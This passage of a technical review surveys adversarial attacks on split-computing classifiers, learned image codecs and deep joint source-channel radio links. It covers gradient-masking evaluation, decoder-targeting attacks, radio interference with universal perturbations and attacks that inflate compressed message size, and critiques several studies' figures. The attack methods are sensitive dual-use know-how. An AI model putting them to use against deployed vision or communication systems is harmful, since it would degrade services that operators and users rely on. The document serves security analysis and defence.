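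The most damaging attack matters most to an operator because the attacker can choose it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FGSM would reduce accuracy to roughly 37% with the shallow bottleneck and 46% with the deep one. Both accuracies are much higher than the baseline's, but a stronger attack could reduce them further.

### Attacks adapted to the codec

Tests of Hyperprior, a codec very similar to those in split computing, show how far masking can mislead. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) passed ImageNet photographs through Hyperprior and other codecs, then classified them with a standard ResNet-50. Hyperprior is a variational autoencoder with a learned entropy model.

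They ran PGD in three ways. The weakest attack used only the classifier. The second followed the gradients through both the codec and the classifier. The third ran every picture through the real codec but calculated the gradients with a network trained to imitate it. This avoids gradient masking because the network's output changes smoothly with small changes to its input. The table shows the accuracy remaining after ten steps with an l∞ budget of 8/255. The last two codecs in the table are designed to produce realistic pictures and fill in plausible detail.

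| Codec | No attack, % | Codec ignored, % | Codec's own gradients, % | Imitation's gradients, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 78.72 | 0.02 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 5.19 | 0.24 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 57.59 | 9.01 | 4.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 56.84 | 6.65 | 7.98 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 23.92 | 26.64 |

Hyperprior would have seemed almost perfectly robust in an evaluation that used only its own gradients, but an attack that used changed gradients reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. An attacker who ignored the codec also did far more damage than one with full access to it. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, the attack did about as well as before, so the original gradients had contained almost no useful information. Furutanpey and colleagues' bottlenecks were different models, and FGSM did find useful gradients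 in them, but nobody has reported repeating the random-number test on them.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes a codec harder to attack. The high-realism version of CRDR resisted attacks better than the low-realism version, but the difference shrank as the attacks improved. At a budget of 8/255 on a sample of 5,000 images, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 400 reduced the high-realism version's accuracy from 24.36% to 6.46% and the low-realism version's from 8.56% to 1.52%. The high-realism version was also already about 16 points more accurate on unaltered images. Realistic codecs seem to make the attacker work harder, but an attacker with a good computer can run 400 steps.

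Codecs like these rebuild a picture, whereas a deep bottleneck feeds a classifier directly. *A Closer Look* tested classifiers of that kind. On MNIST, their accuracy stayed above 10% under FGSM with ε = 0.5. That budget is large enough to turn every picture the same grey, which would leave a classifier guessing among ten digits. PGD with ε = 0.2 reduced accuracy to zero when the researchers restarted it from enough random points. On CIFAR-10, a series of stronger attacks left networks without bottlenecks with no accuracy, while the best bottleneck network kept 15.8%. Other bottleneck networks trained the same way did much worse. Deep bottlenecks may therefore provide some real protection, but not reliably.

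A defence that passes the usual checks for gradient masking may still rely on it. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists four checks that its method passed and presents them as evidence that masking played no part. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds noise inside the network and passed five such checks, even though masking was a source of its robustness.

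Besides rounding and noise, bad gradients can come from a layer that magnifies changes in some directions and almost erases them in others, so that very little of the gradient gets back to the image. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) proposes an attack that measures distortion after every intermediate layer, so it still has a gradient to follow when a later layer blocks the signal from the output.

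#### Compressing before or after the attack

JPEG compression can also remove a perturbation if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The attack reduced accuracy to 23.38%, and compressing the altered images afterwards raised it to 45.86%. This recovery is unlikely to survive an adapted attack, since in experiments by Räber and colleagues, accuracy with JPEG was 60.76% against an attacker who ignored the compression and 0.24% against one who simulated it in the attack.

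Evans and colleagues mainly claim that compressing pictures before an attack makes the attack more damaging. They report that accuracy fell to 8.46% when they compressed the pictures and then ran FGSM. They compare this with an accuracy of 23.38%, but the comparison is misleading because the two attacks appear to have had different budgets. At ε = 0.06, they report 8.46% for compressed pictures and 10.03% for uncompressed ones, a difference of less than two points. The result is also of limited use for split computing, because their attacker changes the pixels of the decompressed picture, while an attacker who acts after the encoder in split computing changes the features themselves.

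### Making one picture decode as another

An attacker can also target the encoder instead of the final answer. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) describe a sender and receiver who use an autoencoder to save bandwidth. The attacker posts an altered picture of a kitten on a website. The sender likes the picture and sends its encoded features, which the receiver decodes into a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The attacker needs only a copy of the autoencoder, not access to the connection between sender and receiver.

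Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, carried out such an attack by matching features. Given an original picture x and a target picture, they searched for the change d that minimises

Δ(z_a, z_t) + C‖d‖.

z_a and z_t are the features of x + d and of the target, Δ measures the distance between them, and C sets how much weight the search puts on keeping the change small. If the features matched exactly, every tail connected to that encoder would produce the same output as it would for the target image. A single altered image could then fool several tasks at once, including some that the attacker knows nothing about.

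Making an autoencoder rebuild a chosen target picture was much harder than fooling a classifier. When a picture had only the small changes that fool a classifier, the autoencoder still rebuilt almost the original. Getting the output closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Kos and colleagues had more success by comparing the decoded picture directly with the target's, a method that had given Tabacof and colleagues only blurred pictures. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) compared three autoencoder designs and found that DRAW, which builds its picture in repeated steps with an attention mechanism, resisted attack best.

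Furutanpey and colleagues used Tabacof and colleagues' attack to argue that generative encoders give attackers another way to attack a system. They altered MNIST test digits so that the networks would read them as "1", then counted how often this worked. The networks classified unaltered digits almost perfectly.

| Network | Accuracy, no bottleneck, % | Accuracy, deep, % | Read as "1", no bottleneck | Read as "1", deep |
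|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.6 | 52.26 | 927 | 1,802 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.57 | 72.66 | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.17 | 34.73 | 448 | 1,641 |

They assume that the 10,000 test digits are evenly distributed, with about 1,000 ones, and treat any count above that as a sign that the attack worked. The MNIST test set actually contains 1,135 ones. The ResNet-50 with a deep bottleneck therefore labelled nine fewer images as "1" than a perfect classifier would have. It labelled more images as "1" than the ResNet-50 without a bottleneck did, but perhaps only because it recognised more of the actual ones in the test set.

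The evidence is stronger in the other two cases. With deep bottlenecks, ResNet-18 must have misread at least 667 other digits as "1", and ResNet-101 at least 506, or 7.5% and 5.7% of the 8,865 digits that aren't 1s. The true shares could be as high as 20% and 19% if the networks recognized none of the actual 1s, but even then the attack usually failed to produce its target answer.

The experiment also tested the wrong kind of encoder for the argument, because a deep bottleneck passes its features to a classifier without reconstructing anything. The shallow bottleneck contains a small autoencoder, but Furutanpey and colleagues didn't include it in this test. They also don't explain which layer's output the attack was meant to match in the networks without a bottleneck. The results suggest that a deep bottleneck can make this particular attack more effective, but they don't show that generative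 encoders in general have this effect.

### Newer tests of learned codecs

Research on learned image codecs gives better evidence that an attacker can control a decoder's output. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made four codecs turn full-size photographs into close approximations of different photographs chosen by the attacker. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on 28-by-28-pixel images.

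Ordinary PGD failed at this. Liang and colleagues explain that a good codec returns nearly the same picture it receives, so PGD begins by adding a faint copy of the target to the original and stops making progress once it has used up its budget. To do better, the attack has to find one of the rare regions where the codec greatly magnifies small changes. It needs large steps to find such a region and small steps to stay inside it, so Liang's team started with large steps and halved the step size after each fifth of the run.

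With ε = 0.10, or about 25 of a pixel's 255 steps, the decoded pictures differed from the target by a typical error of 18 to 31 steps per colour value, depending on the codec. They showed the target's overall content but not its fine detail. The altered pictures also took several times as many bits to send, which might reveal the attack. The experiments covered 22 source photographs and only two targets. An attack can need tens of thousands of steps, and Liang and colleagues compare the computation for a single picture to that of training a small model. The attack is therefore impractical against live video for now, but feasible for someone preparing one picture to upload.

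Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) compared ten families of learned codecs under eight attacks in *NIC-RobustBench*. They measured the difference between the clean and altered pictures before compression and after decompression, to see whether the codec amplified it. Larger codecs tended to amplify it more, with a rank correlation of 0.724 between size and damage. Within a family, the versions that compressed most were the most robust, probably because they blur fine detail. Generative codecs were among the most vulnerable. Their size may explain part of this, but the generative codec QRes-VAE was more vulnerable than ELIC, which has about as many parameters.

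Two black-box attacks did almost no damage, so keeping the codec's weights secret might help. But the weights of a public standard such as JPEG AI, the first standard for learned image compression, cannot be kept secret. JPEG AI can also produce severe errors on ordinary photographs without any attacker. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) cites work in which attacks on the compression stage also affected machine vision systems that used its output.

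Bychkov and colleagues rank codecs' robustness differently from Räber and colleagues. In *NIC-RobustBench*, HiFiC was among the most vulnerable codecs, and small models of the Hyperprior type were among the most resilient. In *Keep It Real*, HiFiC kept more accuracy than Hyperprior under the strongest attacks. The two studies measured different things, and a realistic codec can invent the wrong texture but still leave the object recognisable to a classifier. But Bychkov and colleagues' main attacks also relied on each codec's own gradients, which were useless against Hyperprior in *Keep It Real*. Before choosing a small codec for its robustness, a designer should also attack it with gradients from an imitation of the codec.

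## Interference with the radio signal

An attacker with a radio transmitter only has to be close enough for the receiver to pick up their signal. They don't need to alter the picture or break into the link, but they have much less control than someone who can edit packets.

The receiver gets r + s, where r is the noisy signal that would arrive without an attack and s is the attacker's signal. The attacker can add to the sender's symbols but can't remove them, and drowning them out takes about as much power as the sender uses. *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts attacks that override a cellular signal at slightly under half to about twice that signal's power (−3.4 to +3 decibels). Receivers can easily notice such strong transmissions by monitoring the energy they pick up, so *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) limits its attacker's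 power.

A weaker signal has to push the symbols in a harmful direction, which requires precise timing. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, a radio wave is 12.5 centimetres long. If the attacker's signal arrives at an angle φ from the intended point in its cycle, only a fraction cos φ of its amplitude pushes in that direction. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and moving the transmitter about 6 centimetres farther away reverses the push. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, name poor synchronisation and the effects of the channel as problems unique to wireless attacks. The attacker also can't predict the message, and by the time they have received and analysed it, the receiver has it too. They therefore need a universal perturbation, a single signal that does harm whatever the message.

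This kind of interference mainly endangers DeepJSCC, which has no checksum or authentication tag to reject altered symbols. On an ordinary digital link, it mostly causes packet loss, whether the link carries photographs or features.

### An early case for fragility

In 2022, Sagduyu and colleagues built a small semantic communication system for MNIST's handwritten digits. An encoder turned each picture into 40 radio symbols, a decoder rebuilt the picture from the noisy symbols, and a classifier read the digit from the rebuilt picture. They trained the encoder and decoder to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels, plus a penalty when the classifier did badly. They then retrained the classifier on the rebuilt pictures and repeated the cycle several times. As in other DeepJSCC systems, they trained the decoder with simulated noise.

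Sagduyu and colleagues used the one-step FGSM attack on the picture, on the received signal and on both together. The sender's signal was about three times as strong as the noise (5 dB). An attack of strength 0.3 on the picture reduced accuracy to 0.11, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The MSE was 0.09, compared with 0.019 without an attack. They call this a small distortion and conclude that an attack can change the meaning of a picture that still looks similar.

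An MSE of 0.09 is not small for MNIST, whose pictures are mostly black. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an entirely black picture would have an MSE of about 0.11. Changing every pixel by 0.3 produces an MSE of 0.09 by itself, so the figure may mainly reflect the size of the attacker's change.

The attack on the received signal followed the gradient through the decoder and classifier and scaled the result to a chosen power. Accuracy fell substantially even when the perturbation was weak compared with the noise. Gaussian noise, the usual jamming signal, had to be much stronger than the receiver's own noise to be effective. Adding a perturbation of strength 0.1 to the image further reduced the radio power the attacker needed. *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG* (2022) also found Gaussian noise ineffective against a system that identifies types of radio signal.

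These experiments support the claim that carefully shaped interference does more damage than random noise. They don't show that DeepJSCC is more fragile than a conventional link, because Sagduyu and colleagues didn't test one. Their attack also used the gradient for each message, which a real transmitter could hardly compute in time.

### Attacks that don't need the message

Attackers can avoid the timing problem by preparing a universal perturbation in advance. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) start with no perturbation and pick a random message. If the decoder still reads it correctly, they find a small extra change that causes an error, add it to the perturbation and scale the total back to the power limit. They repeat this with other messages. They then look for a direction that many such perturbations share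 and that still causes errors after random shifts in time. In simulations, the resulting perturbation caused more errors than Gaussian jamming, even against a network with a different architecture from the one used to prepare it.

Chang and colleagues tested universal perturbations on real radios. Their attacker didn't know the target networks or whether the sender was transmitting pictures, video, speech or text, and didn't synchronise with the sender. They trained a network to generate perturbations that worked against a set of surrogate systems, while randomly shifting the perturbations in time, rotating their phase and shuffling the symbols. They also moved the attacking antenna around to record 2,000 examples of its channel to the receiver. A real attacker could estimate this channel from the receiver's transmissions, because a radio path behaves the same in both directions.

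The attack used 1% to 10% of the legitimate signal's power and reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of received images by up to 8.04 dB. PSNR measures picture quality and equals 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixel values from 0 to 1, where MSE is the mean squared error, so a drop of 8.04 dB means the MSE is about six times as large. Attacks aimed at classifiers that used the received video and sound succeeded 81.6% of the time on average, only 8.7% less than attacks with full knowledge of the classifier.

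*DeepGuard* argues that such attacks remain difficult outside simulations because the attacker doesn't know how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver. It lists Chang and colleagues' work among studies that rely mainly on simulations, which overlooks their radio tests. But the objection still partly applies to their work, because they set the perturbation's power as a fraction of the received signal's power. The received power is much easier to know in a laboratory that runs both transmitters.

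### Why training on noise might help

In March 2026, Zhang, Shao and colleagues challenged the idea that semantic communication is fragile. They found that an attacker needs up to 14 to 16 times as much power to cause the same distortion in DeepJSCC as in a classical system. They argue that this is because training on a noisy channel makes the decoder smooth, so small changes in the received signal cause only small changes in the picture.

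Let g be a decoder whose Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, is G. If r is the received signal and x is the original picture, then

‖g(r + s) − x‖ ≤ ‖g(r) − x‖ + G‖s‖.

Let D₀ be the squared error without an attack and D* the squared error the attacker wants. With ρ for the attacker's power summed over all symbols, √D* can be at most √D₀ + G√ρ. The smallest sufficient power ρ* therefore satisfies

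ρ* ≥ ((√D* − √D₀) / G)².

Zhang and colleagues next estimate D₀. Noise with variance σ² on each of N symbols has a total power of Nσ², and the decoder magnifies it by at most G, so they take D₀ to be no more than G²Nσ². Substituting this gives

ρ* ≥ (√D*/G − √(Nσ²))².

Suppose D* = 100 and Nσ² = 4. With G = 2, the attacker needs at least (10/2 − 2)² = 9. Halving the decoder's sensitivity to G = 1 raises this minimum to (10 − 2)² = 64, which makes the guarantee about seven times as strong. The formula applies only while the expression in brackets is positive. With G = 10, it would wrongly give a minimum of (1 − 2)² = 1, although noise alone might already cause the target error.

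Zhang and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which treats the decoder as linear for small changes. The inequality above gives the first bound without this approximation for any decoder with a known G, so the approximation isn't the main weakness.

A bigger problem is that the estimate of D₀ leaves out the error that remains when there is no noise at all. A decoder with G = 0 ignores the signal and always outputs the same picture, but the estimate gives it no error. In the image experiment, DeepJSCC has to fit 3,072 colour values into 768 symbols, so it can't be perfect even on a clear channel. If D_c is the noise-free error, the bound becomes

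ρ* ≥ ((√D* − √D_c)/G − √(Nσ²))².

With D_c = 25, the minimum falls from 64 to 9 for G = 1 and from 9 to 0.25 for G = 2.

It is also uncertain how small training makes G. For small amounts of noise, the average error is approximately

D_c + σ²(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²),

where each λ is the factor by which the decoder magnifies changes in one of N independent directions. Training reduces this total, so it does favour a smoother decoder. The designer can't cheat by multiplying the symbols by 100, as they could with ordinary features, because the system fixes the transmit power.

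Random noise spreads its power over all N directions, while an attacker can put all their power into the direction that changes the decoder's output most. With the same power, the attacker can add up to N times as much squared error, or up to 768 times in the image experiment. A decoder can therefore have low average error under random noise and still be very sensitive in one direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that low error under noise requires a small G, but their inequality shows only that a small G limits the error from noise. They don't report G for the decoders they trained.

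### The bound for classical systems

For the classical system, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the power an attacker needs. They consider an attacker who simply adds Gaussian noise, since the best attack can't need more power than this one. Describing a source of M values to within a squared error D* takes a certain number of bits, and extra noise reduces the number the channel can carry. Once the channel can't carry enough, the error must exceed D*. This gives

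ρ* ≤ ηNσ² / ((MΘ/D*)^(M/N) − 1) − Nσ².

Here η is the signal-to-noise ratio and Θ is the entropy power, which measures how hard the source is to compress. If M = N, η = 10, Nσ² = 4, MΘ = 200 and D* = 100, the limit is 40/(2 − 1) − 4 = 36.

Under Zhang and colleagues' condition, DeepJSCC is more robust than the classical system if its minimum is higher than that system's limit. A minimum of 64 would meet this condition. A minimum of 9 would not, but DeepJSCC could still be more robust, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

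However, the number of bits a channel can carry limits every system, including DeepJSCC. Gaussian noise with a power of 36 would raise DeepJSCC's error to at least 100 too, so its true minimum can't be 64. The contradiction arises because no DeepJSCC system with G = 1 could rebuild this source perfectly, even without noise. The noise-free signal has a power of only 40, and a decoder that never magnifies changes can't turn it into outputs that vary by 200. A correct minimum for DeepJSCC can't exceed the classical limit, so comparing the two can't prove that DeepJSCC is more robust.

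Zhang and colleagues also appear to misinterpret the formula when D* is greater than MΘ. With MΘ = 80 and D* = 100, it gives 40/(0.8 − 1) − 4 = −204. They take the negative power to mean that the classical system fails even without an attack, because it would need more bits than the channel can carry. But their lower bound on the required bits is proportional to log(MΘ/D*), which is negative here, so it doesn't require the channel to carry any bits. For a source of independent Gaussian values, the receiver could meet the target without a signal by always outputting the average. The classical bound therefore gives no information about attack power in this range. The formula is also negative when D* is very small, but in that case neither the classical system nor DeepJSCC can reach the target.

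### Experiments on images and channel feedback

The claim of greater robustness therefore depends on the experiments. The classical system compressed CIFAR-10 images with BPG, a conventional image format, and protected the bits with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, in which each parity check requires a small group of bits to have an even sum. The receiver starts with a confidence value for every bit and passes messages between the bits and the checks until all the checks hold or it reaches an iteration limit.

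Zhang and colleagues designed a new attack for this system. The attacker scores each bit by how many other bits it can influence, how many short loops it belongs to in the network of checks and how weakly the checks constrain it. During transmission, the attacker pushes each symbol towards the point where the receiver is least sure of its bits, giving high-scoring bits ten times the usual weight. In one image test, this attack required about a third as much power as one that used reinforcement learning to decide where to add noise.

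Against DeepJSCC, the attacker repeatedly moves the received signal along the gradient that increases the picture's error, and stops when the error reaches a target. The target is a PSNR of 15 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.03 and a total squared error over the whole picture, D*, of about 97.

The second task was channel feedback, in which a phone reports to a base station how radio signals travel between them. The report was a 32-by-32 matrix, and the target was a squared error of −16 dB, or 2.5% of the matrix's total energy. These are the powers of the most effective attacks:

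| Task | Signal-to-noise ratio | Classical system | DeepJSCC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 12 dB | 0.0075 | 0.11 | 14.7 |
| Channel feedback | 10 dB | 0.031 | 0.5 | 16.1 |

The paper defines attack power as a total over all symbols but gives no units for these results. The results would be implausibly small as totals, since 0.11 is about 0.2% of the total noise power in the image test. If they are averages per symbol, the attacker needed about 11% of the sender's power against DeepJSCC and 0.75% against the classical system.

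The channel-feedback test may not have given both systems the same bandwidth. The classical system sent 256 coefficients of 8 bits each. Even with the fastest settings listed, these 2,048 bits would take about 615 symbols, compared with 256 for DeepJSCC.

### What the 14-fold advantage depends on

The powers in the table come from the best attacks Zhang and colleagues tried, so the true minimum could be lower for either system. Their attack on DeepJSCC consistently used much less power than Carlini and Wagner's method, which explicitly searches for the smallest change. This suggests they hadn't tuned that method well, and a better attack might reduce DeepJSCC's advantage.

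DeepJSCC's advantage also depends on how much damage the attacker wants to cause. A classical link tends to fail all at once, so mild damage takes about as much power as severe damage. DeepJSCC gets worse gradually. If its decoder behaves roughly linearly, reducing the picture quality to 20 dB instead of 15 dB would take at most about a third of the power, and the 14-fold advantage would shrink to less than fivefold.

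Image distortion is a poor measure if the receiver only needs to recognise an object. A smooth decoder limits how much the image can change, but a small change can still mislead a classifier. Changing every colour value by 4/255 is often enough to fool an ordinary classifier and gives an MSE of about 0.00025, roughly 130 times smaller than Zhang and colleagues' target. An attacker who could control the decoder's output this precisely might need far less power than the table suggests.

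Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, give direct evidence that an attack can impair recognition with little loss of picture quality. They trained universal perturbations to make a simulated receiver misclassify one chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by 17 points on MNIST, 18 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, while accuracy on other classes fell by less than 10 points. On MNIST, the perturbation reduced PSNR only slightly, whereas Gaussian jamming reduced it by 20%. An energy monitor would probably notice the perturbation, which Nan and colleagues call imperceptible, because it had 40% of the signal's power and was four times as strong as the noise.

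Some later work considers the receiver's task. In *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026), the attacker tries to increase both signal distortion and error on the task. In *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, Fallahreyhani, Azmi and Mokari (2026) define robustness as preserving both the picture and task performance.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the whole system and sees the received signal, including its noise, before adding the perturbation. This is a useful worst case, but it may exaggerate the weakness of LDPC codes more than that of DeepJSCC. To make a bit uncertain, the attacker has to push the signal away from the value the sender chose. An attacker who doesn't know the bits will strengthen about as many as they weaken, although they could still target the bits that the code protects least. Universal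 perturbations, which don't depend on the particular signal, have worked well against learned decoders, so an attacker who can't see the signal might find DeepJSCC easier to attack. None of these studies tested both systems against such an attacker with perturbations designed for each.

### How far the studies conflict

Sadeghi and Larsson reached the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. They compared a learned system with a simple classical one that used a Hamming code, a basic error-correcting code. Both sent four bits in seven transmissions. Without an attack, the two made about the same number of errors. When the interference had a quarter of the signal's power, the classical system made fewer errors, whether the interference was a universal perturbation or Gaussian noise. But Sadeghi and Larsson had designed the perturbation using a neural network, not the Hamming code, and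 it harmed the classical system about as much as noise did. Nan and colleagues found that their learned system could deliver better pictures under attack than an LDPC system facing only natural noise. But they compared only picture quality, which their attack barely reduces. Of the three groups, only Zhang and colleagues designed strong attacks for both systems.

Zhang and colleagues have a narrower disagreement with Sagduyu and colleagues, who found that shaped interference causes more wrong answers than Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues found that ruining a picture takes more power with DeepJSCC than with an LDPC link. Both findings could be true of the same system. They would conflict only as claims about whether semantic communication is safer overall, which neither study measured.

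When interference stops an LDPC decoder from finding a valid message, the parity checks fail, and the receiver can discard the data and ask for it again. A DeepJSCC decoder outputs a picture even when there is interference, and a classifier will label it. An attacker may need less power to block communication over the LDPC link, but has a better chance of making the receiver accept a wrong answer over the DeepJSCC link.

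## Inputs that inflate the amount of data sent

When a learned entropy model sets the length of each message, an attacker can alter a picture so that its features take more bits to send. The system can then fail even if its answer is correct, because the answer comes too late. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a monitor that checks only answer quality may miss such attacks.

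### How a picture becomes expensive

Less probable features take more bits, so the attacker looks for a small change δ to the picture that makes them as improbable as possible:

maximise −log₂ P(H(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker can run this search with PGD.

The simplest entropy model, called factorised, learns fixed probabilities during training and uses them for every picture. A hyperprior model usually compresses better. It has the device also send a short summary of the features, which both sides use to predict a mean and standard deviation for each value. If the predicted mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a value of 0 has a probability of about 0.38 and takes 1.4 bits, while a value of 5 takes about 18 bits. The attacker can widen the gap between a value and its prediction by changing either one, because the summary also comes from the picture.

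Wrong predictions of the feature values cause most of the increase in data, according to Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*. They attacked eight learned image codecs, then replaced parts of the attacked data with the corresponding parts from the unaltered picture. In one codec, restoring the summary used to predict the feature values reduced the message from 13.67 bits per pixel to 0.84, although the summary itself took only 0.28. Restoring the feature values instead left the message at 13.51 bits per pixel. Restoring the summary also reduced the message more than restoring the values did in five of the other six codecs with a hyperprior.

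### Tests on split networks

Zhang and colleagues tested this attack in *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks*, using split versions of three image classifiers: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and RegNetY-6.4GF. With ResNet-50, clean messages averaged 11.65 kilobytes with the factorised model and 9.62 with the hyperprior. On an otherwise idle link of 1 Mbit/s, the 9.62-kilobyte message takes 77 milliseconds to send. These are the hyperprior results under attack, with sending times for the same link:

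| ε | Message, KB | Increase over clean, % | Accuracy, % | Sending time, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12.35 | 28 | 73.26 | 99 |
| 4/255 | 14.11 | 47 | 71.33 | 113 |
| 8/255 | 16.15 | 68 | 65.62 | 129 |
| 16/255 | 18.79 | 95 | 52.13 | 150 |

Zhang and colleagues also report that at ε = 8/255 the attack increased message size by 21.93% with the factorised model and 46.82% with the hyperprior. These increases appear to be relative to pictures with random noise of the same strength, because the hyperprior's messages at ε = 8/255 were 68% longer than clean ones. The attack reached a 46.82% increase over clean messages, which corresponds to 113 milliseconds, at only ε = 4/255.

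Attacks on message size and attacks on accuracy mostly exploit different parts of the picture. Maps of the bit counts show that the attack on size adds bits mainly in the background, while the attack on accuracy mainly alters the object. With the hyperprior at ε = 8/255, the attack on size reduced accuracy by 6.62%. An attack on accuracy reduced accuracy by 57.10% but made messages only 10.19% longer.

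Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small head. Early layers respond to high frequencies, which are fine detail such as edges and texture, and the entropy model gives more bits to regions that contain a lot of it. Recognising the object depends more on later layers. The attack on size still reduces accuracy, which was only 52.13% at the largest budget. An attacker who wants to keep the answers nearly the same has to accept a smaller increase in message length.

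Poor image quality can also change message length. Severe shot noise, the grain in photographs taken in dim light, made messages 65.31% longer than clean ones on average. Defocus blur made them 53.31% shorter, low contrast made them 67.45% shorter, and snow had little effect. All four conditions reduced accuracy. Because noise from dim light can lengthen messages about as much as the attack at ε = 8/255, an operator can't treat a long message as proof of an attack.

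### Missed deadlines and shared links

At ε = 4/255, the attack adds 36 milliseconds to the time needed to send each message. This may not matter if the camera sends one picture a second. If it sends ten, clean messages fill 77% of a 1 Mbit/s link. Under attack, each second of video takes 1.13 seconds to send, so the backlog grows. After ten seconds, a new message waits about 1.3 seconds before the device starts sending it. At ε = 16/255, the wait is about five seconds.

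The attack also affects other users of the link. If two such cameras share a 2 Mbit/s link and the attacker targets one of them at ε = 8/255, the total load rises from 1.54 to 2.06 Mbit/s. This is more than the link can carry, so both cameras fall behind.

Late answers can do harm even if the system keeps responding. In *Denial of Deadline*, Tavori, Sela and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that track objects with a small onboard network and refine the results with a larger one in the cloud. The cars ignored cloud results that took more than 250 milliseconds. About 4,000 valid requests, sent in short bursts, raised the delay for the slowest 1% of other users' requests from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds. Tracking quality fell by 7.0 points on average on a standard score, and by 18.7 points in the worst-affected stretches of video. The bursts overloaded the cloud servers without lengthening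 any messages, so the study provides evidence about the effects of delay but not about attacks on entropy models.

### Larger increases in image codecs

Attacks can increase message length by far more than 95%. In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked learned codecs that rebuild the whole picture, with a typical change of 7/255 per colour value. Codecs with the same kind of hyperprior as Zhang and colleagues used produced messages 3.5 to 33 times as long, depending on the quality setting. A codec that also predicts each value from neighbours it has already coded produced messages up to 56 times as long. Factorised models were the most robust, with messages 1.6 to 2.5 times as long. The much smaller increases in split networks may come from their simpler encoders, or the attack on them may have been weaker. Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't separate these explanations.

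Liu and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, preparing the pictures with a network that imitates JPEG. The resulting messages grew to at most 1.95 times their normal length. JPEG was generally more robust than the learned codecs, even though the attacker's network imitated it. This suggests that a learned codec adds to the risk, but Liu and colleagues didn't run a white-box attack on JPEG.

Recent codecs are still vulnerable. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports an average of 17.97 bits per pixel under attack at ε = 16/255. An uncompressed colour picture normally takes 24, so the codecs had lost most of their benefit. Bychkov and colleagues found that one family of codecs strongly resisted attacks on picture quality but was the most vulnerable to attacks that increase compressed size.

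Attacks can also use up the device's computing time. When Liang and colleagues altered pictures to make them decode as something else, one codec, whose entropy model predicts each value from earlier ones, could no longer finish encoding in a reasonable time.

The attack is harder if the attacker doesn't know which compression setting the device will use. Wu and colleagues tested pictures that were each designed to work at every setting. In a codec with a separate network for each setting, the average increase in data sent fell from 8.52 bits per pixel to 1.16. In a codec with one network for all settings, it fell only from 7.64 to 5.25.

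An attacker who supplies the codec can build in a backdoor instead of searching for perturbations. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) describes codecs that compress ordinary pictures normally but produce much longer messages when a picture contains a hidden trigger.

### Smoothing the background

Zhang and colleagues' defence removes fine detail from the background before the device encodes the picture. It measures detail by total variation, TV(x), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Starting from the received picture x′, the device looks for a picture x that minimises

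½‖x − x′‖² + λTV(x).

The first term keeps x close to the received picture, the second rewards smoothness, and λ sets the balance. The device approaches the solution in small steps:

x ← x − αm((x − x′) + λg(x)).

Here α is the step size, g(x) is the slope of the total variation, and m is a mask that controls how much each region changes. The mask comes from the entropy model's probabilities, enlarged to the size of the picture. Objects usually have improbable features, so m is small there and they stay sharp. The background has more probable features and gets smoothed.

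| ε | Message after smoothing, KB | Compared with clean, % | Accuracy before smoothing, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.76 | −9 | 73.26 | 70.82 |
| 4/255 | 9.55 | −1 | 71.33 | 70.15 |
| 8/255 | 11.02 | +15 | 65.62 | 67.22 |
| 16/255 | 13.44 | +40 | 52.13 | 59.87 |

According to the paper's abstract, smoothing makes messages about 9% shorter than clean ones and lowers accuracy by about 2%. This is true only at the smallest budget, and the accuracy loss is relative to attacked pictures without smoothing. Zhang and colleagues don't report the accuracy loss on unaltered pictures, which matters more in practice because a device that doesn't know which pictures are attacked has to smooth them all.

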